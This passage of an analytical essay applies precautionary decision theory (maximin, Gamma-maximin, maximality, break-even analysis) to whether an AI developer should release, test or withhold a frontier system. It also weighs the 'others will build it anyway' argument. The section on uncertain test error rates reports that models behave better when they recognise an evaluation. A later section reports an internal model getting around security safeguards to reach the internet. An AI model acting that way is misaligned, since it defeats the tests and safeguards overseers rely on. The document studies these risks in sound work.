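2. They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that they cannot accept.

Rawls thought the conditions worked best in combination and regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, and argues that climate change and genetically modified crops plausibly meet the conditions. Sunstein observes that the crop example now looks badly dated, which is a reason to apply the conditions carefully to a new technology. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that a handful of distinct navigation practices capture them better.

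### Does frontier AI meet them?

AI's long-run effects probably meet the condition that reliable probabilities are unavailable. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. But he also thinks that regulators rarely lack probabilities completely and can usually give at least a range.

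A company with test results may be able to put a range on the probability of some near-term harms. If so, it has good reason to replace maximin with Gamma-maximin, which uses that range. If everyone agrees that the probability of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, maximin would still require the company to avoid that outcome, whatever it had to give up. In the release example, a *p* in that range would give full release an expected value of at least 99.5, and Gamma-maximin would recommend it.

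Some of the feared outcomes, such as human extinction or an attack that kills a great many people, are clearly unacceptable, but others, such as a rise in spam, are not. The condition also requires that the cautious option guarantee an acceptable minimum. Withholding the technology may not do that if the world would be dangerous even without it.

Hopster finds that scholars of the precautionary principle, despite their other disagreements, all seem to require that a threat be realistic. Given the expert panel's forecasts, an AI catastrophe is difficult to dismiss as far-fetched. But realism is hard to judge because, as Sunstein points out, anyone who can dismiss a threat as unrealistic must know something about its probability, and the principle is supposed to apply where people do not. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging a threat by the scientific arguments for it, such as its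 coherence with other knowledge and its similarity to past cases, instead of by its probability.

Any such test needs a cutoff, and uncertainty about a system can make the cutoff unusable. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, raises this problem for a different kind of precaution, the protection of AI systems that have a significant chance of being sentient. Estimates of that chance have such large margins of error that nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold a system falls on. A regulator deciding whether a new system poses a "realistic" threat of catastrophe could face the same difficulty.

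The condition about gains is the most disputed. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Someone with a fatal illness that AI might help cure cares a great deal about gains above the present minimum. Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence rests on the claim that nearly everyone alive is in roughly that position.

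Growiec and Prettner's planner takes the opposite view because, under their preferred assumptions, people already have nearly all the welfare that wealth could ever bring. Evidence about the probability of danger would not settle that disagreement.

The size of the relevant gain also depends on the decision. If a company withholds one system, people lose only the difference between that system and what they would have used instead, which for many users may mean a slightly worse assistant for some months. They would lose much more under a permanent worldwide ban on frontier AI. It would be a mistake to use the benefits of the whole technology to argue against a delay by one company, or to use the modest loss from one delay to justify a ban.

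The economist Jonathan Aldred instead reads the condition as saying that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, so people need not think the gains are small. This makes the condition easier to meet, but it rules out weighing catastrophe against benefits, and many people who worry about AI would still accept some risk for a large enough benefit.

### What precaution costs

Sunstein says the principle is correct but trivial if precaution costs almost nothing. But real precautions are often expensive. A society might face 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 1,000 lesser but still very bad hazards, some of them 90 percent likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything it has on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the very likely hazards.

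Maximin can also rule out what Sunstein calls "miracles." Suppose that allowing a technology, rather than banning it, would bring anything from a net loss of $10 million to a net gain of $2 billion a year. Maximin recommends the ban, even though the largest possible loss is fairly small and the largest possible gain is 200 times as large.

Precautions can create uncertain risks of their own. A company that withholds a system capable of finding software flaws may leave hospitals open to attackers who have other tools, and it may have no reliable probability for that either. In earlier work, Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle would therefore forbid both regulating and not regulating. The usual reply, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely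 equal. This answers the objection that the principle forbids every option, but the company still has to examine the dangers of both releasing and withholding the system.

Sunstein rejects the familiar objection that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. It may be absurdly risk-averse to refuse a gamble whose odds are known to be excellent, but a person who has no idea of the odds isn't doing that. The objection is much more persuasive when people know that the probabilities fall within a narrow range.

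Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when the range of costs and benefits is known. Suppose a new technology, such as a use of AI, would cost society $500 million, and its benefits could be anything from $600 million to $500 billion. Nobody can say which figure in the range is most likely. A ban would still be a bad idea, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost by $100 million. If costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, the method could not determine whether a ban was justified.

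In the release example, full release breaks even at *p* = 0.10 and limited release at about *p* = 0.13. These thresholds do not settle the company's decision, but they show that further tests would only have to establish whether *p* is above or below each one.

Sunstein thinks maximin is most reasonable when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, their possible gains are similar, and following the rule does not require very large sacrifices. He also considers strong protective measures reasonable against a potential catastrophe of unknown probability when people cannot safely wait to learn more, even if the measures sometimes turn out to be excessive.

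### Peterson's impossibility result

The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more radical objection in 2006, arguing that the precautionary principle, understood as a rule for choosing between options, is logically inconsistent with other reasonable principles of choice. Stewart has since strengthened both of Peterson's theorems.

The first theorem concerns a version of the precautionary principle based only on the probability of catastrophe. This rule forbids a plan that is more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, and permits both if they are equally likely to cause one. Peterson combines it with a very modest principle, that a plan improves when a worse outcome becomes less likely and a better one correspondingly more likely. The two conflict, as the following case shows.

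| State of the world | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Less likely | A million people die | A billion people die |
| Least likely | A billion people die | A million people die |

Both plans lead to catastrophe in the same two states, so the precautionary rule permits either. But plan X swaps plan Y's two catastrophes between those states, which makes the worse one less likely. The modest principle therefore permits only X.

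A supporter of precaution can avoid this result fairly easily by using the severity of a catastrophe to choose between plans that are equally likely to cause one. The second theorem is harder to avoid because it uses a weaker version of precaution. A plan is unacceptable if it is *sufficiently* more likely than the alternative (say, by two percentage points) to cause an equally bad catastrophe, provided that neither probability is negligible. This requirement conflicts with the condition that people may sometimes accept a greater chance of catastrophe in exchange for other benefits.

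| Plan | Catastrophe | Modest benefit | Great benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Y | 3% | 7% | 90% |

The precautionary rule forbids plan Y, so anyone who thinks Y's much better chance of a great benefit makes it acceptable must reject the rule. Stewart's trade-off condition requires only that the riskier plan be acceptable in at least one such pair of plans.

Peterson's original proof relied on stronger assumptions, including that people can rank every pair of options. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected that precaution matters most where people cannot do this. In Boyer-Kassem's view, calling an outcome catastrophic means that ordinary benefits cannot make up for it, so a defender of precaution should reject the trade-off condition.

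Stewart's versions refer only to which plans are acceptable, so they do not require people to rank every pair of options or to say which of any two events is more likely. They therefore cover ambiguous probabilities and incomparable values. A person may find plan Y acceptable without thinking it better than X or equally good. This answers the complaint about incomparable options, but someone can still hold that no benefit makes a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe acceptable. The theorem's proof takes only a few lines because the trade-off condition is close to the negation of the precautionary rule. The theorem is useful because it shows how much a strict supporter of precaution must reject. A developer who followed the rule could never replace a system with a much more useful one that was sufficiently more dangerous.

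### Versions of precaution that survive

Softening the rule brings other difficulties. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) shows that a precautionary rule that ignores small differences in catastrophic risk and allows some trade-offs can produce circular preferences. If each version of a system is slightly more useful than the last and adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, a difference the rule ignores, a developer might prefer each version to the one before. But after ten steps the risk has risen by two points, enough for the rule to favor the first version over the last. *A novel type of precautionary argument for situations of severe uncertainty* (Fumagalli 2025) defends a kind of slippery slope argument for precaution, which may be a natural response to such sequences.

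Alternatively, the rule could ignore any catastrophic risk below a fixed threshold. Stefánsson shows that regulators then couldn't evaluate products separately. If the threshold is 0.5 percent, ten systems with independent risks of 0.1 percent each would all pass, but their combined risk would be about 1 percent. The regulator would have to evaluate together everything it will ever approve, which is impossible.

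Several forms of precaution avoid these results. Stefánsson's theorems do not apply under complete ignorance, where people cannot say that one outcome is more likely than another. Gardiner's principle avoids the theorems if it is restricted to such cases, but it would then rarely apply. Developers often know enough to judge that a new system is more likely than an older one to help an attacker, and Stefánsson doubts that anyone is ever completely ignorant. Precaution can also limit which decision rules a regulator may use, set the standard of evidence for taking a threat seriously, or place the burden of proof on the developer. Peterson's argument does not apply to these uses because none of them is a rule for ranking options.

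Gamma-maximin avoids this problem by allowing trade-offs. If *p* is at most 0.08, a company that uses it will choose full release, even though withholding would avoid the danger entirely. Strict supporters of precaution may find that too lenient. Paul Bartha and coauthors have developed an approach closer to the strict view, in which people first avoid catastrophe and then maximize expected value among the remaining options. If withholding carried no risk of catastrophe, a company following this approach would withhold at any *p* above zero.

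Stewart discusses a rule that works in the reverse order, first discarding every option that is not E-admissible and then applying Gamma-maximin to the rest. In Troffaes's coin example, this rule excludes option 5 and selects option 3, whose lower expectation is 2.28. In the release example, all three options are E-admissible, so the company still withholds.

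## Testing, limited release and choices made in sequence

So far the company has had to choose immediately, using only the evidence it already has. In practice it can usually look for more evidence first, and a good enough test can make all the rules give the same answer.

Suppose a test costs 4 and passes 90 percent of safe systems and 20 percent of dangerous ones. The company runs it and releases the system to everyone only after a pass. This plan is worth

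0.9 × 100(1 − *p*) − 0.2 × 900*p* − 4 = 86 − 270*p*.

| Option | Expected value at *p* = 0.02 | at *p* = 0.10 | at *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then full release after a pass | 80.6 | 59 | 18.5 |
| Full release now | 80 | 0 | −150 |
| Limited release now | 25.4 | 7 | −27.5 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plan beats all three original options under every admissible distribution. It is therefore the only permissible choice under maximality, and also the best choice under Gamma-maximin, minimax regret and expected value for any best guess in the interval. People in the company no longer need to agree about *p* to choose it.

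The test is useful because either result moves the whole interval for *p* outside the range from 0.091 to 0.130. By Bayes' rule, *p* lies between about 0.005 and 0.069 after a pass, where full release is best, and between about 0.14 and 0.73 after a failure, where withholding is best. Much ambiguity about *p* remains after either result, but the best choice is the same throughout each interval.

Testing is only slightly better than immediate release at the optimistic end of the interval, *p* = 0.02. If the test cost 5 instead of 4, immediate release would be slightly better there, and maximality would permit it again. Gamma-maximin would still favor testing at any cost below 22.5.

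### When the error rates are uncertain

A company can measure how often safe systems pass by trying the test on systems with a long record of harmless use. It may have few dangerous systems to try it on. Let *q* be the share of dangerous systems that pass. The plan is then worth

86 − 90*p* − 900*pq*.

If *q* could be anything from 0.2 to 0.9, the plan's value ranges from 80.6 down to −139. At *q* = 0.9 the test passes safe and dangerous systems equally often, so its result doesn't help distinguish them. Maximality again permits the plan and all three original options, and Gamma-maximin again selects withholding.

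One reason to doubt *q* for AI systems is that they may behave differently when they recognize a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often tell tests from real use, though not as well as people could. The same year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models took fewer covert actions when they recognized a test. A dangerous system that behaves better when tested will pass more often than it should, and its developer may not know how much more often.

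Running the same test again would not help much with this problem. The company would do better to study the test itself, for example by training systems to misbehave and checking how many it catches. If the company found that *q* was below about 0.23, the plan would again be the best option on every admissible distribution.

### Steps that cannot be undone

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, explains why keeping options open has value even for someone who is indifferent to risk. It considers a natural area that could be either developed or preserved. Preserving the area leaves both choices available later, when people may know more, while development cannot be reversed. The expected benefits of development therefore have to exceed its costs by enough to make up for the lost flexibility.

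Suppose the company has settled on *p* = 0.08, so that full release is worth 20. If it waits a year, it gives up a tenth of the benefit but learns for certain whether the system is dangerous, so waiting is worth 0.92 × 90 = 82.8. If it learned nothing during the year, releasing the system afterward would be worth only 10.8. The difference of 72 is the expected loss the company avoids by learning before it acts.

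Being able to withdraw a system has a similar value. A company that runs a system on its own servers can switch it off, but it cannot recall copies of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) once it has published them. If withdrawal reduced the loss from a dangerous system from 900 to 300, full release would be worth 100 − 400*p*. That is 92 at *p* = 0.02 and 0 at *p* = 0.25, so releasing would be at least as good as withholding throughout the interval. This reduction in loss depends on noticing the harm in time. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, such as the deaths that Bostrom counts.

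A limited release can itself serve as a test. Suppose vetted users have the system for the first tenth of its useful life, with a tenth of the usual gain or loss from limited release. Monitoring catches 80 percent of dangerous systems in that time and raises no false alarms. If the company then releases the system to everyone unless it has found a problem, the plan is worth

3(1 − *p*) − 20*p* + 90(1 − *p*) − 0.2 × 810*p* = 93 − 275*p*,

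which is 87.5 at *p* = 0.02 and about 24 at *p* = 0.25. This is better than the original test throughout the interval. It would be worse if a few vetted users could do serious damage, or if the dangerous behavior appeared only when millions of people had access.

### How fast to adopt

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. A "disaster" may occur, in which the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Sectors using it then suffer damage in proportion to its productivity, and some cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming.

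Let *Q*₀ and *Q*₁ be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, *g*₀ and *g*₁ their growth rates, and *r* the discount rate. Let *D* be the damage as a multiple of *Q*₁. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive and η the chance that the sector cannot switch back, the sector should switch when

*Q*₁ − *Q*₀ > μλη × [*Q*₀/(*r* − *g*₀) + (*D* − 1)*Q*₁/(*r* − *g*₁)].

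The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck, which includes the output the old technology would have produced and the lasting damage from the new one.

In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20 percent, with an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. Half of the sectors using the technology get stuck with it, and damages run from one to five times output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

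Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, because faster growth also makes the possible damage grow faster and makes the distant future matter more compared with a few years' delay. The formula implies that the faster-growing technology should reach its first sectors sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, and its last ones later. If the damages were smaller than the technology's own output, faster growth would speed up adoption.

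These times depend heavily on the starting point. The illustration assumes that the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so early adopters gain nothing. If it were 20 percent more productive from the start, then under the same formula with 2.6 percent growth, the first sectors would switch after about 3 years and the last after about 35. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions. They also find that firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage, and that temporarily banning the technology in the sectors with the greatest potential for harm can work better than leaving firms alone.

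In their model, society learns about the technology just by waiting, however few people use it. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. In his two-period model, the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period as follows, where an optimist is someone who would adopt the technology even with no prospect of learning more.

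| Source of learning | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
| Research alone | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Suppose that in the release example, full release is worth 100 − 1000*p* in each of two periods, with the second counted at 90 percent of the first, and the chance of discovering a danger equals the share of users who have the system. If the company can withdraw the system, releasing it to everyone is worth 190 − 1090*p*, so it should go ahead at any *p* below about 0.174 instead of 0.10. If it cannot withdraw the system, it should start with about 65 percent of users at *p* = 0.08 and about 44 percent at *p* = 0.11. If it had no chance of learning more, it would start with everyone at 0.08 and no one at 0.11.

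A developer can learn about harms such as spam and fraud by watching how people use a system, and then correct its mistakes. The case for learning through wide use is much weaker when the harm is a catastrophe, because nobody may be able to correct anything afterwards.

In two other models, the best policies adjust as evidence arrives. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), the regulator can release an algorithm immediately or test it first in a restricted setting, or sandbox, and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. The paper finds that this achieves the best outcome for society, whereas taxes do not, because the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025) finds that a sandbox with a changing limit on quantity gives the best worst-case outcome across the ways the developer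 might learn, a criterion similar to Gamma-maximin.

### Pacing when safety research may not work

Waiting reduces risk only if people use the time to make the technology safer. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can guarantee without knowing how productive safety research is. In the model, a laboratory divides growing computing power among serving customers, improving its models and making them safer. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. It also wants to delay no advance by more than a year, so that a rival does not take the lead. Both limits must hold at every level of productivity that the regulator cannot rule out.

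The numbers follow a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The ceiling on risk is about 5 percent a month. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to stay within that ceiling, so research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity the scenario assumes. The total is 17.2 months, and 30 are available. If true productivity could be less than 17.2/30, or about 57 percent, of the assumed level, no policy can guarantee both promises.

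One policy comes fairly close to that limit. The laboratory spends a year on safety alone and then follows its original development path. Because computing power doubles every six months, the path then takes an eighth of the total computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. The policy fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. At exactly 69 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. Gan leaves the question open for levels between 57 and 69 percent.

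Slowing down can also increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, cutting the share of computing power for capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with dangerous models for longer. Early in the scenario, a month of safety research helps a lot because the models are not very dangerous and most of the risk lies ahead. After about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research increases the risk, because the current model is already very dangerous and there is little development left to protect. Bostrom's optimal delays also depended on how quickly research reduces the risk.

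Gan describes the figures as judgments, not estimates, and assumes that the laboratory obeys and that the regulator can measure the monthly risk. The more general result, which needs no particular figures, is that if safety research might achieve almost nothing, no one can guarantee a ceiling on risk below the level the final model would pose without that research. The ceiling that can be guaranteed depends on what the evidence can rule out, as does the upper bound on *p* under Gamma-maximin.

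### Elga's bets in sequence

Plans like these involve several choices, and a rule that seems reasonable for one choice can go wrong over a series. Elga's two bets on rain show how maximality can do so. If someone's credence in rain spans 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of bet A, which wins if it stays dry, ranges from $12.50 to −$5, and that of bet B, which wins if it rains, ranges from −$7.50 to $10. Someone who follows maximality may therefore refuse bet A and then bet B, passing up the $5 that taking both would guarantee, even though they knew in advance that they would be offered both.

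Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that maximality should apply to whole plans. Accepting both bets is worth $5 on every distribution and refusing both is worth $0, so the rule forbids refusing both. It still permits a plan to take only bet A or only bet B.

Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, Sally has just refused bet A and is considering bet B. In the other, she is offered only bet B. Bet B's possible payoffs and Sally's beliefs about rain are the same in both. If she may refuse bet B when she was never offered bet A, it is hard to see why she may not refuse it after refusing bet A. Elga finds the claim that breaking a plan is irrational in itself no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

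Another reply requires later choices to be consistent with earlier ones. Refusing bet A makes sense only if the probability of rain is at least 0.6, so someone who refuses it might drop every lower probability from their credal set, and would then take bet B. But nothing has happened to make rain more likely. Elga points out that, on this view, putting on a rain poncho would make a person confident that it was going to rain. Lennertz's proposal, developed from Moss, avoids this because accepting a number leaves the credence unchanged.

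A bettor who follows gamma-maximin can secure the certain $5 by reasoning backward from the last choice, according to work by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich that Mogensen describes. Someone who already holds bet A will take bet B, because that turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5. Someone who has refused bet A will refuse bet B, because its lower expectation is −$7.50. The bettor can therefore see that accepting bet A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, and so accepts bet A. Looking ahead helps a follower of maximality less, since they may still refuse bet B after refusing bet A.

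Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not established the case against imprecise credences. The bets seem to show that maximality is an incomplete guide to a series of choices, but that is a problem about how to act on an imprecise credence. It gives no reason to think that the evidence about rain, or about a new AI system, supports one exact number.

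### A run of permitted steps

A developer can fall into the same trap. Suppose full release first requires spending 20 units on preparation, such as renting data centers and training support staff. Preparing and then releasing is worth 80 − 1000*p*, which ranges from 60 to −170, so maximality permits the company to start. Once the preparations are finished, the 20 units are already spent, so releasing is worth between 80 and −150, and maximality also permits the company to withhold. If it withholds, it has lost 20 units and would have done better on every distribution by withholding at the outset.

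This could easily happen in a company where one team approves the spending and another approves the release, each with a sound argument that its own decision was permissible. To prevent it, the company could compare whole plans before taking the first step and write down what evidence would make it stop. A plan to prepare and then cancel for no new reason would fail the comparison, but a plan to prepare and then cancel if tests put *p* above 0.15 might well pass, and a company that canceled on those grounds would have no reason for regret.

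Requiring the company to be consistent with its earlier choices would be riskier. Once it had paid for the preparations, such a rule could oblige it to release a system that it would otherwise be free to withhold. The company would avoid wasting 20 of its own resources by exposing other people to a possible loss of 900. Sally's case is relevant because past spending does not change what will happen to those people. Comparing plans is valuable before the company commits itself, but afterward the freedom to stop is well worth wasting 20.

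### Paying to avoid free information

Someone with a precise credence who maximizes expected value never expects to be worse off for receiving free information, since they can always ignore it. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that this is not true of someone who follows Gamma-maximin, because learning can widen a credal set, an effect called dilation.

The person in the earlier example, whose credence in rain, *c*, runs from 0.1 to 0.8, is offered a bet on a fair coin that has been tossed out of sight. The bet wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The coin is independent of the weather, so the bet has an expected value of $2.50 for every value of *c*. A reliable forecaster who has seen the coin and knows tomorrow's weather then offers to reveal whether the two "match," meaning either heads and rain or tails and no rain.

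If they match, the coin landed heads if and only if it is going to rain, so the credence in heads changes from 0.5 to *c*, which could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. If they do not match, it changes to 1 − *c*, which could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. With either answer, an exact credence becomes a wide range.

The bet on heads is now worth 25*c* − 10 after a match and 15 − 25*c* after a mismatch, the same as Elga's bets B and A. Either value can be negative, so a follower of Gamma-maximin will refuse the bet whichever answer they hear and end up with nothing. Without the answer they would take a bet worth $2.50, so they should be willing to pay up to $2.50 to avoid hearing the answer. According to Mogensen, later work by Bradley and Steele shows that maximality permits people to avoid information in such cases but does not require it.

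An AI safety test with uncertain error rates can have the same effect. When *p* runs from 0.02 to 0.25 and *q* from 0.2 to 0.9, the probability of danger lies between about 0.005 and 0.25 after a pass, and between 0.02 and about 0.73 after a failure. Both ranges are wider than the one the company started with.

The company might want to avoid such a test even when it is free. Suppose *p* lies between 0.02 and 0.08, so that Gamma-maximin selects full release, with a lower expectation of 20. If the company runs the test, it will release the system after a pass and withhold it after a failure. This plan is worth 18 in the worst case, where *p* = 0.08 and *q* = 0.9, because the failures are then only noise and some of them stop a release that was worth making. A company following Gamma-maximin would therefore pay up to 2 to avoid the test.

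People exposed to the system have good reason to object. If *p* is 0.08 but only 20 percent of dangerous systems pass, testing first is worth 68.4 and releasing without a test is still worth 20. Skipping the test spares the company a possible loss of 2 but gives up a possible gain of 48.4.

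## The argument that others will build it anyway

Testing and waiting look less attractive if a rival will release a similar system in the meantime. Several developers who think AI could be disastrous give a version of this argument as their reason for building it. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic calls its work on AI "a calculated bet." If powerful AI is "coming regardless," the company would rather have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." According to Scher and colleagues, xAI's Elon Musk has also indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would happen without him.

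The argument has three premises:

1. The technology is coming whether or not this developer takes part.
2. A careful developer makes the technology less dangerous than its rivals would.
3. Taking part does not speed up the race enough to cancel that advantage.

If all three are true, taking part is better than staying out, even if nobody knows whether the technology will do more good than harm. The argument concerns only whether one developer's contribution is positive or negative on balance.

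### The release example with a rival

Suppose the company must choose between full release and withholding, and a rival will release its own system if the company withholds. The rival's system is worth +60 if it is safe and −900 if it is dangerous, and its probability of danger is always 0.03 higher than the company's. Both options are now measured from a world in which nobody releases such a system, so withholding is no longer worth 0. It is worth

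60(1 − *p* − 0.03) − 900(*p* + 0.03) = 31.2 − 960*p*.

| | Expected value | At *p* = 0.02 | At *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 − 1000*p* | 80 | −150 |
| Withholding | 31.2 − 960*p* | 12 | −208.8 |
| Release minus withholding | 68.8 − 40*p* | 68 | 58.8 |

The two ranges overlap, but release is better than withholding on every distribution, by about 59 to 68 units. Maximality therefore rules out withholding. Gamma-maximin also favors release, because its lowest expected value is −150, compared with −208.8 for withholding.

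Less than half of the advantage of releasing comes from safety. The gap of 0.03 in the probability of danger contributes 960 × 0.03 = 28.8, and the rest comes from the assumption that the company's system is more useful than the rival's when both are safe. Releasing would still be the better option throughout the interval if the rival's system were 2 percentage points safer than the company's. A careless company with a better product could therefore use the same calculation to justify release.

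### If the rival might hold back

If the rival releases only with probability *r*, withholding is worth *r* × (31.2 − 960*p*). At *p* = 0.25, release is better only if 208.8*r* > 150, so *r* must exceed about 0.72 for release to be better on every distribution. Below that, maximality permits both options again.

The calculation also assumes that the company's release keeps the rival's system off the market. Suppose the rival releases with probability *a* if the company withholds and *b* if it doesn't, and that the effects of the two systems simply add up. Release is then better than withholding only if *a* − *b* exceeds 0.72. If the rival will release whatever the company does, *a* and *b* are both 1, and release is better only when *p* is below 0.10, as in the original problem. Taken literally, "others will build it anyway" is therefore not enough to justify release. The company's system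 also has to displace the others or make them safer. Displacement seems doubtful in an industry where several companies sell competing models.

The comparison also becomes indeterminate if the two dangers are unrelated. If the rival's probability of danger can lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.28, whatever the value of *p*, each option keeps its earlier range, but the difference between them runs from −162 to 288.8. The company might be withholding a dangerous system while the rival builds a fairly safe one, or the reverse.

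Gamma-maximin favors release even then, because the rule depends only on the two lower expectations. It also favors release if the company knows nothing about *r*, since *r* could be 1 and withholding could then be worth −208.8. Minimax regret favors withholding in that case, because the largest regret from withholding is 80, compared with 150 for release. When withholding also has a terrible worst case, a company that follows Gamma-maximin may therefore release because it knows too little about its rivals.

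### Is it coming regardless?

Amodei argued in January that the idea of stopping or substantially slowing powerful AI is "fundamentally untenable" because it is so simple to make, emerging from the right combination of data and computing power. Even if all the democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would continue. He did see a way to slow development slightly, by denying those countries advanced chips for a few years and using the time gained to build more carefully.

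That proposal points to an ambiguity in the premise. Even if someone is bound to build the technology eventually, they may not build it as soon, and a delay has value if people use it well. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China might gain a couple of years. A single company's pause would presumably gain less time, because the company also has rivals at home.

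In the release example, with *p* at 0.25, the rival's probability of danger is 0.28. If safety research removes about 22 percent of that danger before the rival releases, withholding becomes the better option, leaving aside the loss from delaying the benefits. At the rates in Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, that reduction takes just over four months if research removes half the risk each year, and more than two years if it removes a tenth. Whether a short delay is enough therefore depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody knows.

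Methods spread, and better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computing power. But Scher and colleagues also point out that frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which governments could track because the supply chain is concentrated. It seems hard for one company to stop the technology, but at least possible for the leading governments to slow it.

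Two AI developers delayed training new models in 2026. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* reports that in September, Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. That month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the delay proactive, not a response to an incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable.

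These delays are short, and Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, notes that other forces are still pushing for acceleration. But the delays are evidence against treating *r* as fixed at 1, at least for American rivals. They provide little evidence about Chinese rivals, the ones Amodei now emphasizes. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei said in December he would support a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that included China.

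### Do careful developers make AI safer?

A careful developer could reduce danger through its own systems or by changing what its rivals do. Anthropic has some evidence of both. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since 2023, ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite, credits the policy with making the company's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) is also quite unsure whether this was worth the effort. The 0.03 in the example stands for how much such safeguards lower the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

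OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its release, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have now done so. Laws in California, New York and the European Union draw on the same idea. Some companies also added filters against requests related to biological weapons. Some of this might have happened without Anthropic, but the timing makes some influence likely.

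That influence seems to have led to paperwork and less burdensome safeguards more than to restraint. In assessing its own strategy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its danger thresholds did not produce the agreement about risk it had hoped for and that governments have moved slowly. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's.

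### Speeding up the race

A careful entrant also adds competition. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that many people once understood Anthropic to have said it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. By April 2026 he considered its models clearly at the frontier. Two months later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape." It is hard to say how much sooner any of this came because of Anthropic, since there is no record of what would have happened without it.

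The release example shows roughly how much the company's entry can speed up the race before the argument fails. Suppose entry hurries everyone, so that the system the company releases is more dangerous by *d* than it would have been in a slower race. Entering and releasing is worth 100 − 1000(*p* + *d*), and staying out is worth 31.2 − 960*p*, as before. Entering is better for every *p* in the interval only if *d* is below about 0.059, and staying out is better for every *p* in the interval if *d* is above 0.068.

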